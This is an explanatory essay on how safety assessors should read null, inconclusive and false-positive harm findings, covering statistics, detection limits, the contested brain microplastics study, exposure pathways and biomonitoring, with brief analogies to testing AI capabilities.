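# Interpreting null and inconclusive harm findings in the safety assessment of new substances and AI systems

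## What a study that finds no harm can and cannot say

Safety assessors try to find out whether a substance, a medicine or a computer system is likely to hurt people, how badly, and under what conditions. Much of their evidence consists of null results. A result is null when researchers look for a harm and do not find it, usually because the difference between two groups was not statistically significant or because no harmful events occurred. Toxicologists can get null results when they feed a food additive to rats, epidemiologists when they compare workers who handled a solvent with workers who did not, drug regulators when they review the side effects in a trial, and AI developers when they test whether a model can do something dangerous.

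Null results are hard to interpret because very different situations produce them. The substance may be harmless, or it may be harmful and the researchers may have studied too few people, stopped too early or measured the wrong thing. Summaries often describe all of these cases as "no evidence of harm". Interpretation is even harder when the same researchers have detected something alarming, such as a chemical in the blood of most of the people they sampled, because readers have no obvious way to combine that finding with the reassuring one.

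### Four terms

Suppose researchers follow people who used a new substance and people who did not, and count how many in each group fall ill. They often report a risk ratio, which is the proportion of users who fell ill divided by the proportion of non-users who did. A ratio of 1.0 means no difference, and 2.0 means users fell ill twice as often.

The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the substance had no effect and all the other assumptions behind the analysis were true. By convention, a result is called significant when p is 0.05 or lower. A high p value means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. The same data may be just as unsurprising if there is a large effect. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, therefore warns against taking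 a high p value as evidence of no effect.

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated level. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that an analyst can find a 95% confidence interval by testing every possible effect size, not only "no effect", and keeping those with a p value above 0.05. Effect sizes near the middle of the interval fit the data better than those near its ends. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over many studies would contain the true effect. This does not mean that a single published interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

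Statistical power is the probability that a study would produce a significant result if an effect of a stated size existed. Researchers calculate it before they have data, and it differs for each effect size. A study may be nearly certain to detect a tenfold increase in illness but nearly certain to miss a 10% increase. If a study has 90% power to detect an effect, about 90% of many repetitions of the study would produce a significant result if that effect existed. As Greenland and colleagues point out, this does not mean that when the result is not significant, there is a 10% chance that the study missed a real effect.

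None of these numbers shows how much harm would matter. To judge that, an evaluator must set the smallest harm of concern, which is the smallest effect that would change the decision, before anyone reads the data. This threshold is a judgement about consequences, and it should be lower for a cancer than for a passing rash. Clinical researchers use a similar threshold, the minimally important difference. *Why proper understanding of confidence intervals and statistical significance is important* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2021) recommends that investigators specify and justify that difference in advance, with the views of both clinicians and patients, and adds that any effect at all might count where the outcome is death.

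### Two studies with the same p value

The reports of two hypothetical studies of one substance both contain the sentence "there was no significant difference in illness (p > 0.05)". The risk ratio is 1.0 in both, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 1.1 in the larger study and from 0.3 to 3.3 in the smaller one. The exact p values would not distinguish the studies, because a risk ratio of exactly 1.0 gives a p value of 1 in both. The intervals differ because the larger study observed many more cases. If the illness is rare, the larger study would have had roughly 850 cases in each group, and the smaller one five or six.

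Suppose the regulator had decided beforehand to restrict the substance if it raised the risk of illness by 20% or more (a ratio of 1.2). The larger study rules out a rise of that size. The smaller study barely helps the regulator decide, because its results are compatible with the substance tripling the risk or cutting it by more than half. These conclusions depend on the threshold as well as the data. If the threshold had been 5%, perhaps because the illness is fatal and millions of people use the substance, the larger study would have been inconclusive too.

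Reports often merge four findings that an evaluator needs to distinguish. The examples here are invented and use 1.2 as the smallest harm of concern.

| Finding | What it takes | Risk ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shown | The whole interval lies on the harmful side of "no effect" | 1.5 (1.3 to 1.7) |
| Harm above a stated size excluded | The whole interval lies below the smallest harm of concern | 1.0 (0.9 to 1.1) |
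| Inconclusive | The interval contains both "no effect" and the smallest harm of concern | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.3) |
| Not tested | Nobody collected data on this harm, in these people, at this exposure | None |

A very large study can fall into two rows. An interval from 1.04 to 1.16 shows a harm and also excludes a harm of 1.2 or more, so a regulator could accept that the substance makes some people ill and still leave it on the market. "Excluded" is shorthand, because the interval depends on assumptions about how the researchers chose participants, lost track of some of them and selected analyses to publish. Greenland and colleagues therefore object to calling effects outside the interval refuted. If a study is badly run, even a narrow interval does not exclude the effects outside it. "Not tested" is easy to overlook, because researchers who report a trial in adults rarely state that children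 remain unstudied.

Hemming and Taljaard compared two real trials that differ in the same way, although neither had a significant main result. The first compared N95 respirators with ordinary medical masks for health care workers and reported "no significant difference". Its interval probably ruled out any worthwhile benefit from the respirators. The second tested the antiviral combination lopinavir–ritonavir in patients with severe Covid-19 and reported "no benefit", although its results were compatible with both benefit and harm. Neither team had specified a smallest important difference, so Hemming and Taljaard had to work out plausible ones afterwards, which is a weaker basis than a threshold set beforehand.

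### The case against "negative" trials

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a short note in the BMJ, is the best-known objection to merging these findings. It argues against calling a trial "negative" when it did not find a significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial showed there is no difference, when usually it only failed to show that there is one.

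"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," a 1995 paper by Altman and Bland, argues that many trials are too small to rule out a real difference between treatments. It cites a survey of 71 trials with p above 0.1, all published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better. The paper also describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators reported a calculation that called for 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they were looking for was real, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as if the treatments were identical. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective,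 although the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

Misreadings of this kind can also accumulate across many studies. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, found a significant effect, but when reviewers pooled the trials, they found a 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland blamed the run of non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated streptokinase's value.

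The error that counted against a useful treatment in those cases makes a dangerous exposure look safe in a safety study. Altman and Bland saw that this changes who should have to prove their case. Doctors can reasonably decline a new treatment until someone shows that it works, but people go on being exposed to a suspected public hazard while the evidence is missing. Altman and Bland's examples included pesticide residues in drinking water, electromagnetic fields and leukaemia, and the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy from cows. They doubted that a lack of clear evidence in such cases could justify doing nothing.

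A null result counts against a suspected harm if the study would probably have detected it, and a likelihood ratio can express by how much. Altman and Bland did not claim that null results never count, which would make it impossible to clear any substance. They accepted that no one can prove the absence of a relation, and they advised readers to ask whether any data exist, then to look at the size of the association and its confidence interval instead of the p value. Where the suspected harm is serious and exposure is widespread, they wanted researchers to look for evidence against the link, for example with case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease.

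### How often leading journals still make the error

Twenty-seven years later, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, checked whether the habit persisted. They examined 50 randomised trials published between 2017 and 2020 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All were two-arm trials designed to show that one treatment was better, and their main results were not statistically significant. Two reviewers independently classified each abstract's conclusion.

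In 28 of the 50 abstracts (56%), the conclusion suggested no difference between the treatments. Another 19 (38%) stated only that the difference was not significant, which the reviewers considered technically correct but uninformative. Two preferred one treatment anyway, and one described the result as uncertain. Although 48 of the 50 abstracts reported a confidence interval, only one used it to justify its conclusion.

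One of the review's examples is ORBITA, a trial in 230 patients with angina that compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure. Treated patients could exercise for 16.6 seconds longer than the others, with a confidence interval from 8.9 seconds shorter to 42 seconds longer. The investigators concluded that the procedure did no better than placebo, even though the interval included the 30-second gain they had designed the trial to detect.

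RIGHT-2 tested glyceryl trinitrate in 1,149 patients with a presumed stroke. The odds ratio for a poor outcome, a measure similar to the risk ratio, was 1.25, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.60. "No significant difference" would have been an accurate summary, but it would have hidden that most of the interval lay above 1, on the side of harm. The RIGHT-2 paper instead described a range from a trivial benefit to a clinically significant hazard, and called for more trials. Readers who have only the p value cannot tell which inconclusive results lean heavily towards harm or benefit.

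The 56% figure probably overstates the rate of outright errors somewhat. Hemming and colleagues did not check whether each interval excluded effects large enough to matter, so some of the 28 conclusions may have been right, though unexplained. They also read only abstracts, where space is short, and more than 40 of the trials came from two of the four journals. The problem also occurs in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimated that between 76% and 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect. Their coding was strict and counted softer phrases such as "the groups were similar". None of the articles specified the smallest effect of interest. The rate did not change significantly between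 2009 and 2021, but this does not show that it stayed the same.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

The other common confusion is about whether a study has detected a hazard, an exposure or a risk. A hazard is the harm an agent can do, exposure is how much of the agent reaches someone, and risk is how likely harm is given both. *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, from the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee, defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm under defined conditions of exposure. Drain cleaner in a locked cupboard is a serious hazard but a small risk as long as the cupboard stays locked.

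Finding a chemical in someone's blood shows that the person was exposed to it, but not that the chemical can do damage or that this amount of it will. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a national survey of environmental chemicals in people's bodies, and CDC's *Interpretation of the Data* cautions that a measurement in blood or urine does not by itself mean that the chemical causes disease. For lead, separate studies have given researchers a good understanding of the health risks at different blood levels. For many other chemicals, researchers lack that understanding, so they cannot tell from the measurement whether the level is safe or dangerous.

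Research can also establish a hazard without establishing the risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether agents can cause cancer, and reserves the word "risk" for an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. IARC's *Preamble 2019* (2019) records that the agency changed the title of its monograph series that year from the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to the "identification of carcinogenic hazards". Similarly, a study that finds no excess illness among lightly exposed people may bound the risk at that exposure, but it does not show that the agent is harmless to people who receive a hundred times as much.

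An AI system's capability is related to harm roughly as a hazard is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between conditions that can lead a system to produce harm and the probability and severity of that harm. A test showing that a model can perform a dangerous task does not establish who will use it or what defences they will meet, which is why *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) calls for assessors to examine both the model and the setting in which people deploy it.

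### The order of checking

An evaluator assessing a null result can start with the measurement. Could the instrument have detected the agent at the levels that matter? Did the agent reach the people, or the organ, that it might harm, and at what dose? How large an effect could a study of that size have found? Could the design have shown the harm, given whom the researchers followed, for how long, and what they counted? Did the researchers set a margin in advance and test for safety directly? Finally, how much should the result change anyone's mind, alone and alongside other studies? This order saves work because a failure at an early step can make the later answers worthless. For example, if an insensitive blood test has put exposed people into the "unexposed" group, even a very narrow confidence interval around the difference between the groups may fail to rule out a harm that matters.

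## Check what the instrument could detect

Laboratory instruments rarely read exactly zero, even when a sample contains none of the target substance. Electronic noise adds to every reading, as do traces of the substance in the air, glassware and chemicals. Analysts therefore run blanks, which go through the same steps as the real samples but should contain none of the substance. If the blanks average 10 units, a sample that reads 11 might contain a little of the substance or none. To decide, the analyst needs to know how much the blanks vary.

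### Currie's three limits

Chemists long disagreed about how far above the blank a reading had to be to count as a detection. Lloyd Currie, of the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), compared the detection limits given by different published definitions. The highest was nearly 1,000 times the lowest, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*. In 1968 he proposed three limits based on statistical hypothesis testing. *Limits of Detection and Quantification in Analytical Chemistry* (2019) describes his scheme as the internationally accepted basis for such calculations.

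The formulas below assume that the laboratory has run enough blanks to know their average and standard deviation (SD) well, that readings follow a bell curve, and that readings scatter as much at low amounts as in the blanks. The example is invented and uses a blank SD of 2 units.

| Limit | Height above the blank average | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level | 1.645 × SD | 3.3 units | A reading above this counts as a detection |
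| Detection limit | 3.29 × SD | 6.6 units | The laboratory will detect a true amount of this size 95% of the time |
| Quantification limit | 10 × SD | 20 units | From here up, the scatter is no more than 10% of the amount |

The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 SDs above the average. A sample with none of the substance will therefore give a reading above the critical level 5% of the time. If the blanks average 10 units, any reading above 13.3 counts as a detection.

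If a sample truly contains 3.3 units, its readings scatter around 13.3. Half of them fall below the critical level, and in those cases the laboratory misses the substance. It would detect a true amount of 5 units about 80% of the time and 6.6 units 95% of the time, because 6.6 is another 1.645 SDs above the critical level. Between 6.6 and 20 units, the laboratory can usually detect the substance but can only roughly estimate the amount.

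Detection is therefore a matter of probability, much like statistical power, and an evaluator should ask for the chance of detecting the amount that matters. (In tests of AI models, elicitation has a similar role, because weak prompting can leave a capability unseen.)

The limits depend on the blanks as well as the instrument. If a laboratory compares each sample with a single blank, the error in that blank adds to the error in the sample, and all three limits rise by a factor of about 1.4. Contamination that varies from day to day raises the SD and therefore the limits, so a very sensitive instrument in a dirty room may have a poor detection limit. A laboratory that runs no blanks can't use the formulas to calculate its limits because it has no SD.

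Published detection limits are not all comparable either. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines the limit of detection as the blank average plus a multiple of the blank's SD, with the multiple chosen for the desired confidence level. Many laboratories use three, which gives 6 units in the example, close to Currie's 6.6. But a laboratory that also uses 6 units as its threshold for reporting a detection will miss half of the samples that contain 6 units.

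### Why a non-detect is not zero

When a reading falls below the critical level, the laboratory in the example can report "less than 6.6 units" as an upper bound. The test had at least a 95% chance of detecting 6.6 units or more, so the true amount is probably lower, but it could be 0, 3 or 6. This result is very reassuring if harm begins at 500 units, but not if it begins at 5. Readers therefore can't judge how reassuring "not detected" is unless the report also gives the limit.

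Researchers also have to average and compare samples, some of which have no exact value. Statisticians call such data censored. The usual shortcut is to replace every non-detect with zero or with half the detection limit. Around 1990 Dennis Helsel, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, advised his colleagues in *Recommended Techniques for Interpretation of Censored Data* not to do this, and not to delete the non-detects either, since that would leave only the higher values. His later paper, *Fabricating data* (2006), argues that substitution amounts to inventing values and can hide real differences and trends or create false ones.

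Suppose a river contains 1 unit of a pollutant every year. The old instrument had a detection limit of 10 units and the new one has a limit of 2, so neither detects the pollutant. If an analyst records each non-detect as half the detection limit, the recorded level falls from 5 units to 1, and the river appears five times cleaner. If the pollution had really risen from 1 unit to 4, the new instrument would have detected it, but the record would still have shown a fall, from 5 to 4.

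Substituting zero avoids this artefact but biases the average downwards. PracticalStats' *NADA2* (2020) points out that either substitution replaces varying values with one repeated number, which lowers the standard deviation. Confidence intervals calculated from such data can be too narrow, so a study may appear to rule out harms that it has not ruled out.

Better methods use only what the laboratory knows, which is that the value is below the limit. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They count those patients as having survived at least that long, rather than inventing a date of death. Analysts can adapt these survival methods to chemical data, where the known limit is a maximum instead of a minimum. They can also assume a shape for the distribution and find the version that best fits both the measured values and the number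 of non-detects.

### More detections without more risk

As detection limits fall, laboratories find substances in more people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the median blood level of a chemical is 1 unit and that two-thirds of people have between a third of a unit and 3 units. An instrument with a detection limit of 10 units would find the chemical in about 2% of people, while one with a limit of 0.1 units would find it in about 98%. The second result would seem more alarming, although people's exposure would be the same.

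Testing for more substances has a similar effect. With Currie's 5% false-positive rate, a laboratory that screens a clean sample for 200 chemicals should expect about ten false detections. A rise in the number or frequency of detections is evidence of rising exposure only if the researchers used the same detection limits and list of substances throughout. The danger depends on the dose and the route of exposure.

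### The plastic in the brain

Microplastics are plastic fragments less than 5 mm across, and nanoplastics are those smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. They are hard to measure in the body because plastic in the laboratory can contaminate the samples.

Nihart, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Bioaccumulation of microplastics in decedent human brains*, measured microplastics in tissue from autopsies, mostly in New Mexico. The median concentration in the frontal cortex was 3,345 micrograms per gram in people who died in 2016 and 4,917 in the 2024 group. The 2024 figure is about half a percent of the tissue's weight and more than ten times the concentration in liver or kidney. In 12 people with dementia, the median was 26,076 micrograms per gram. A 1.4 kg brain with the 2024 concentration throughout would hold about 7 grams of plastic, which popular accounts compared to a plastic spoon.

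To get these figures, the team dissolved about half a gram of tissue in potassium hydroxide, a strong alkali, and spun the liquid in a centrifuge until the remaining solids formed a pellet. They heated roughly a milligram of the pellet to 600°C to break large molecules into fragments, a process called pyrolysis. Their equipment separated and identified the fragments, and software matched them to those of 12 common plastics. Polyethylene, the plastic used in carrier bags, made up on average 75% of the total plastic in the brain.

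### Fat that looks like polyethylene

In November 2025 a group of European scientists challenged the study in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*. Their published letter, *Challenges in studying microplastics in human brain*, cites "limited contamination controls and lack of validation steps". In the longer accepted manuscript, *Matters arising*, Monikh, Materić and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the results have no quantitative or qualitative value.

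Their main objection is that any fat left in the pellet can register as plastic. Polyethylene and much of a fat molecule are both long chains of carbon atoms, which heat breaks into similar fragments. Monikh and colleagues describe the brain as about 60% fat, compared with less than 5% for a normal liver or kidney. The 60% can apply only to dried tissue, since a fresh brain is mostly water, but the brain is still much fattier than the kidney.

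In the original paper, Nihart and colleagues reported that the alkali removed 99.4% of the mass of liver and kidney samples but only 91.8% of the mass of brain samples. Half a gram of liver therefore left a pellet of about 3 mg of solids, and half a gram of brain left about 41 mg. They considered the larger pellet consistent with more plastic. However, their 2024 figures imply that plastic made up only about 6% of the brain pellet and about 7% of the liver and kidney pellets, so the brain's apparent excess came almost entirely from its larger pellet. Leftover tissue that mimicked plastic could produce this pattern. The calculation is rough, because it combines median concentrations with average pellet weights, and the 2016 samples fit less well (about 4% for brain, 2% for liver and 7% for kidney).

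The two sides also interpret the same spectra differently. Nihart and colleagues saw fewer long carbon fragments than pure polyethylene produces, and suggested that the plastic had aged and oxidised, in which case they would have underestimated the amount present. Monikh and colleagues think the long fragments were scarce because much of the material was not polyethylene.

A footnote in the supplement supports the critics. The dementia values came from samples treated only with alkali, and they fell when Nihart and colleagues later removed lipids with benzene. This shows that the original values were too high or at least unstable, but the footnote does not give the size of the fall, so it does not show that they came mostly from fat. In the study's favour, the supplement also reports no significant relation across brains between how completely the tissue dissolved and how much polyethylene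 was measured (p = 0.21). However, without a confidence interval, this null result from around fifty brains cannot exclude a relation strong enough to matter.

### What the blanks covered

Monikh and colleagues also wrote that the study did not report procedural blanks, which go through every step of the process. Nihart and colleagues had tested the alkali and the storage formalin and found no contamination that could explain the results, but these blanks covered only part of the process. In the autopsy room, pathologists cut the organs on polyethylene boards and stored tissue in plastic jars. Nihart and colleagues argued that the jars could not be an important source of contamination, because they were about 80% polypropylene and the samples contained little polypropylene, but this does not rule out contamination from the cutting boards.

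Their arguments from comparing samples were stronger. All the organs went through the same handling, so contamination from the boards would not easily explain why the brain had ten times as much plastic as the kidney. The 2016 samples also contained less plastic than the 2024 samples, despite spending at least seven years in storage rather than a few months. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre replied that consistent procedures could produce consistent contamination, for example from laboratory gloves and polyethylene body bags. This weakens the claim that the plastic came from the body but does not explain the differences between organs. In *Scientists may be overestimating the amount of microplastics in the environment*, McNeil and Clough (2026) have since identified gloves as a source of inflated counts in environmental samples.

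In a separate check, the team stained particles from five brains with a fluorescent dye and counted between 63 and 502 in each, compared with 25 in a blank of pure water. The team ran only one blank, which is too few to calculate a standard deviation, so it is uncertain whether 63 lies above the critical level.

Even a perfect blank would not have settled the argument about fat, because a blank contains only alkali and no brain tissue. To settle it, researchers need similar tissue that is known to be free of plastic. Two Leiden biologists, writing in The Independent (*New study challenges claim about microplastics in the human body*), suggest using chicken embryos still sealed in the egg. Researchers also need a positive control, a sample with a known amount of plastic added, to show that the method can find plastic and measure it correctly.

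The study's other confirmations were weaker than they looked. A second laboratory, at Oklahoma State University, obtained consistent values for five brains, but it used the same heating method on pellets that had already been through the alkali, so any fat in them would have misled both laboratories. The team also identified individual particles with infrared light, but that instrument loses sensitivity at around 20 micrometres, and most of the brain particles were at least a hundred times smaller. According to the supplement, the team found good matches to a polymer in only three of the five brains, and rayon, a cellulose fibre, appeared in all three. Another infrared technique did match ethylene-based plastics in all five.

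Some of the critics' arguments are also weak. The accepted manuscript calculates that the reported plastic would amount to more than a quadrillion flakes per gram of brain and doubts that so many would fit. But flakes that small would together fill less than 1% of the tissue, and the calculation uses about twice the median concentration that Nihart and colleagues reported for 2024. Monikh and colleagues also suggest that rising obesity, by adding fat to the brain and liver, explains the increase since 2016. This is possible, but the study had no data on body weight, so neither side can test it.

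### The wider dispute

The problem extends beyond one paper. In January 2025, the environmental chemist Cassandra Rauert and colleagues at the University of Queensland concluded that pyrolysis was not yet suitable for identifying polyethylene or PVC in human samples. According to Futurism's *Wait… All Those Studies May Have "Detected" Microplastics in the Human Body*, they listed 18 studies that had not properly accounted for false signals from tissue. A Guardian investigation, republished by Mother Jones as *Scary Findings on Microplastics in Our Bodies May Be Flawed* (2026), found seven studies that other researchers had formally challenged. None of the critics alleged misconduct.

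Another disputed study linked plastic in artery plaques to heart attacks and strokes. As ConsumerAffairs' *Scientists question high-profile microplastics studies after contamination concerns* reported, critics objected that the researchers had not tested blanks for background contamination. Surgeons had removed the plaques in operating rooms, where much of the equipment is plastic, so the researchers needed blanks from those rooms as well as from the laboratory.

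Matthew Campen, who led the brain study, defended it in a formal response published in December, *Reply to: Challenges in studying microplastics in human brain* (Campen, West and colleagues, 2025). He told Chemistry World (2026) that researchers were using the best methods available and that the consistency between laboratories was becoming clear. ConsumerAffairs reported his argument that critics had not produced data showing that the findings were wrong. That is fair, since nobody has measured how much of the signal in those brains came from fat. But critics can show that a measurement is unreliable without knowing the right answer, and laboratories that share a method can agree because they share an error. Campen now acknowledges the resemblance between lipids and polyethylene in his March 2026 slides, *Micro- and Nanoplastics and Human Health*.

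Ewoud Lauwerier, a plastics specialist at the campaign group OceanCare, sees the challenges as ordinary scientific debate and has pointed out some critics' industry ties. Lauwerier is right to consider motives, but laboratories can test for interference from fat regardless of who raises the issue.

The dispute was still unresolved by September 2026. The Transmitter's *Measuring plastic in the brain* (2026) described the methods as improving but incomplete, and quoted Dušan Materić, who co-wrote the challenge, as saying that researchers were still publishing papers without enough quality control. Some plastic probably enters the human body, given how much people eat, drink and breathe in. The brain study does not reliably establish how much reaches the brain, and the evidence that the amount is rising depends on the same uncertain measurements.

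### What a false detection does to a health finding

False detections can make a harmful substance look safe. In an invented study of 1,000 people, 200 have a substance in their blood, and it doubles their risk of an illness from 10% to 20%. The laboratory detects the substance in all 200, but contamination also produces detections in 400 of the other 800. The 600 people classed as exposed have an illness rate of 13.3%, compared with 10% in the rest, so the measured risk ratio is 1.33 instead of 2.0. A small study could easily miss a difference of that size. If every detection had been false, the researchers would have compared people with contaminated samples to people with clean ones, and a null result would belong in the "not tested" category.

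Overestimating the amount causes a different error. Suppose researchers find no illness in people whose tissue appears to contain 5,000 units of a substance, but the true amount is 500. Their null result would make 5,000 units seem safe, even though nobody they studied had that much. If they did find illness, the same overestimate would make the substance look less potent than it is, because they would attribute to 5,000 units the harm caused by 500.

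Random contamination usually weakens a real association and would create a false one only by chance. Errors that are more common in sick people are a more serious problem for a positive finding. Fatty artery plaques are more likely to rupture, and if their fat also registered as polyethylene, patients with "plastic" in their plaques would have more heart attacks even if plastic had no effect. Longer operations on sicker patients could produce the same result by exposing the samples to more plastic. Nobody has shown that either happened in the artery study, but blanks from the operating room and tests for interference from fat would have helped rule them out.

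The dementia result has similar problems. Nihart and colleagues pointed out that dementia shrinks the brain and damages the blood-brain barrier, which could raise plastic levels, and wrote that "no causality is assumed". Later papers have been less careful. *The human microplastic burden and brain health*, a perspective from May 2026, presents the plastic spoon as an established measurement. *Aging in a highly polluted world*, a review from a month later, cites the dementia samples as "direct histological evidence" of a link between plastic and neurodegeneration.

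## Trace the route from source to target and estimate the dose

A laboratory can reliably detect a solvent in the soil under a factory even if nobody has swallowed, breathed or touched it. The good health of the factory's neighbours is evidence about the solvent's safety only if a meaningful amount reached them.

### The five elements of an exposure pathway

The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) assesses health risks at contaminated sites. It looks for five elements in each exposure pathway from a source of contamination to a person: the source, movement through a medium such as air or groundwater, a point where people come into contact with the contaminant, a route into the body, and a population that uses that point.

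A pathway is "completed" if all five elements are present and "eliminated" if at least one was absent throughout the period in question. It is "potential" if an element is missing or unknown but the assessors cannot rule it out.

ATSDR's *Exposure Pathway Categories* illustrates the scheme with a solvent facility that opened in 1983 and soon had several large spills. Three nearby residents had drunk from private wells since the 1950s. They first tested the wells in 2015, found elevated levels of the solvent trichloroethylene, and switched to public water in 2020.

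| Element | Before 1983 | 1983–2015 | 2015–2020 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (spills and a leaking tank) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Movement (through groundwater to the wells) | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure point (the wells) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Route (drinking) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Population (the residents) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pathway | Eliminated | Potential | Completed | Eliminated |

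The table covers drinking only. Solvent vapour can also rise from the ground into houses, and an assessor would trace that pathway separately.

The long "potential" period would make a null result from a health study hard to interpret. Suppose many households had the same history, and researchers found no excess illness among them up to 2015. The solvent might have reached the wells in 1984 or in 2014, so nobody could tell whether the result covered three decades of exposure or one year. ATSDR warns assessors not to rule out a pathway until they have checked the quality of the data for every period, because the wells may have been contaminated during decades when nobody tested them.

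### "Indeterminate" and "no apparent hazard"

Whether a completed pathway makes anyone ill depends on the contaminant's concentration and toxicity, and on how long and how often people take it in. ATSDR's assessors weigh these factors and then assign one of five conclusions. The older names for these conclusions come from ATSDR's *Appendix H* and the current ones from its *Developing Conclusions*.

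| Category | Older name | Current name | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent public health hazard | Short-term exposure, acute and/or intermediate hazard | Less than a year of exposure could harm people, and they need quick help |
| 2 | Public health hazard | Long-term exposure, chronic hazard | More than a year of exposure could harm people |
| 3 | Indeterminate public health hazard | Lack of data | Critical information on exposure or toxicity is missing |
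| 4 | No apparent public health hazard | Exposure, no harm expected | People may take in the contaminant, but too little to make harm likely |
| 5 | No public health hazard | No exposure, no harm expected | The contaminant does not reach anyone |

ATSDR prescribes different sentences for categories 3, 4 and 5 so that a careless summary doesn't describe them all as "no evidence of harm". In category 3, assessors write that the agency "cannot currently conclude" whether the exposure could harm people, and they list the missing information. If exposure may be high, they can recommend blood tests, environmental sampling or a health study. In category 4, they write that they do not expect harm and explain why. They may still recommend reducing the exposure, but only as a precaution.

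Assessors use professional judgement to decide between the two categories. *Appendix H* encourages those with even limited data to choose a category other than "indeterminate" (category 3) where they can, and to explain the limits of the evidence. This discourages them from using category 3 to avoid hard decisions, but a "no apparent hazard" verdict may then rest on little evidence, so readers should look for the explanation as well as the label.

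### What a blood or urine test shows

Biomonitoring measures chemicals, or the products the body makes from them, in samples such as blood and urine. It can show that a chemical got into someone, which a soil or water sample cannot. CDC explains that the result combines the amounts the person swallowed, breathed in and absorbed through the skin. It does not identify the source or the route. Dioxins have many sources, and *Biomonitoring and Biomarkers* describes tracing the actual one as difficult and sometimes impossible.

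The result also depends on the chemical's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. Suppose that a chemical has a half-life of 6 hours, that a meal raises its blood level to 100 units, and that the laboratory's detection limit is 1 unit. After one day the level is about 6 units. After two days it is about 0.4, and the laboratory reports a non-detect. *Interpreting biomonitoring data* gives two possible explanations for a non-detect: the person had no exposure, or the body had already excreted the chemical. Researchers often cannot tell which is correct because they do not know when the last exposure occurred.

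Persistent chemicals have the opposite effect. Someone who absorbs 10 micrograms a day will eventually carry about 4 micrograms of a chemical with a half-life of 6 hours, but about 26,000 micrograms of one with a half-life of five years. A survey would find the persistent chemical in far more people and at far higher levels, although the daily intake was the same.

People take in bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics and can linings, at meals, and it leaves the body quickly. *New Exposure Biomarkers as Tools for Breast Cancer Epidemiology, Biomonitoring, and Prevention* reports that the level in one person's urine varies so much within a day that a single sample may not distinguish people with high long-term exposure from those with low exposure. Researchers can combine several samples or look for a longer-lasting trace. For example, ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise equipment,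 attaches to haemoglobin in the blood and leaves a record of several months' exposure.

### The dose taken in and the dose at the organ

*Toxicology*, a position paper from the German Society of Toxicology, distinguishes external from internal exposure. Researchers estimate external exposure from the amounts of a substance in air, food and other media, and they measure internal exposure in the body or calculate it with a model. The two can differ greatly. If someone swallowed 100 micrograms of a chemical, for instance, the gut might absorb only 20, and the liver might turn 19 of those into an inactive form before the blood carried them further, leaving 1 microgram that could act on another organ.

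The same person also gets 10 micrograms on the skin and absorbs a tenth of it. That microgram enters the blood without passing through the liver first, and it doubles the active dose. An evaluator who added up external doses would count only a 10% increase, because the skin received a tenth as much as the mouth.

BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* (2023) explains that the body quickly converts BPA into a product that no longer acts like oestrogen. A urine test that measures BPA and this product together is a reasonable guide to how much BPA someone took in, but a poor guide to how much active BPA reached an organ.

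Poor absorption can also mean that an exposure is harmless even when the estimated dose looks worrying. ATSDR describes a site where the estimated dose of a metal exceeded the health guideline. The assessors still chose category 4, because the body could absorb little of the metal, the sampling overstated people's contact with it, and the doses were far below those that had caused harm in studies. These guidelines include safety factors, so exceeding one is a reason to look more closely but doesn't by itself show that harm is likely.

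Toxicologists can also start from the levels of a chemical measured in people's blood or urine. They compare these with the level that intake at a guideline value would produce, which *Development of Screening Tools for the Interpretation of Chemical Biomonitoring Data* calls a biomonitoring equivalent. Calculating that level requires knowing how the body handles the chemical.

### Working out a margin of exposure

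The margin of exposure is the dose at which effects begin in studies, divided by the dose people receive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that effects in rats begin at 0.5 mg (500 micrograms) per kilogram of body weight a day and that adults take in 0.5 micrograms per kilogram a day. The margin is then 500 divided by 0.5, or 1,000.

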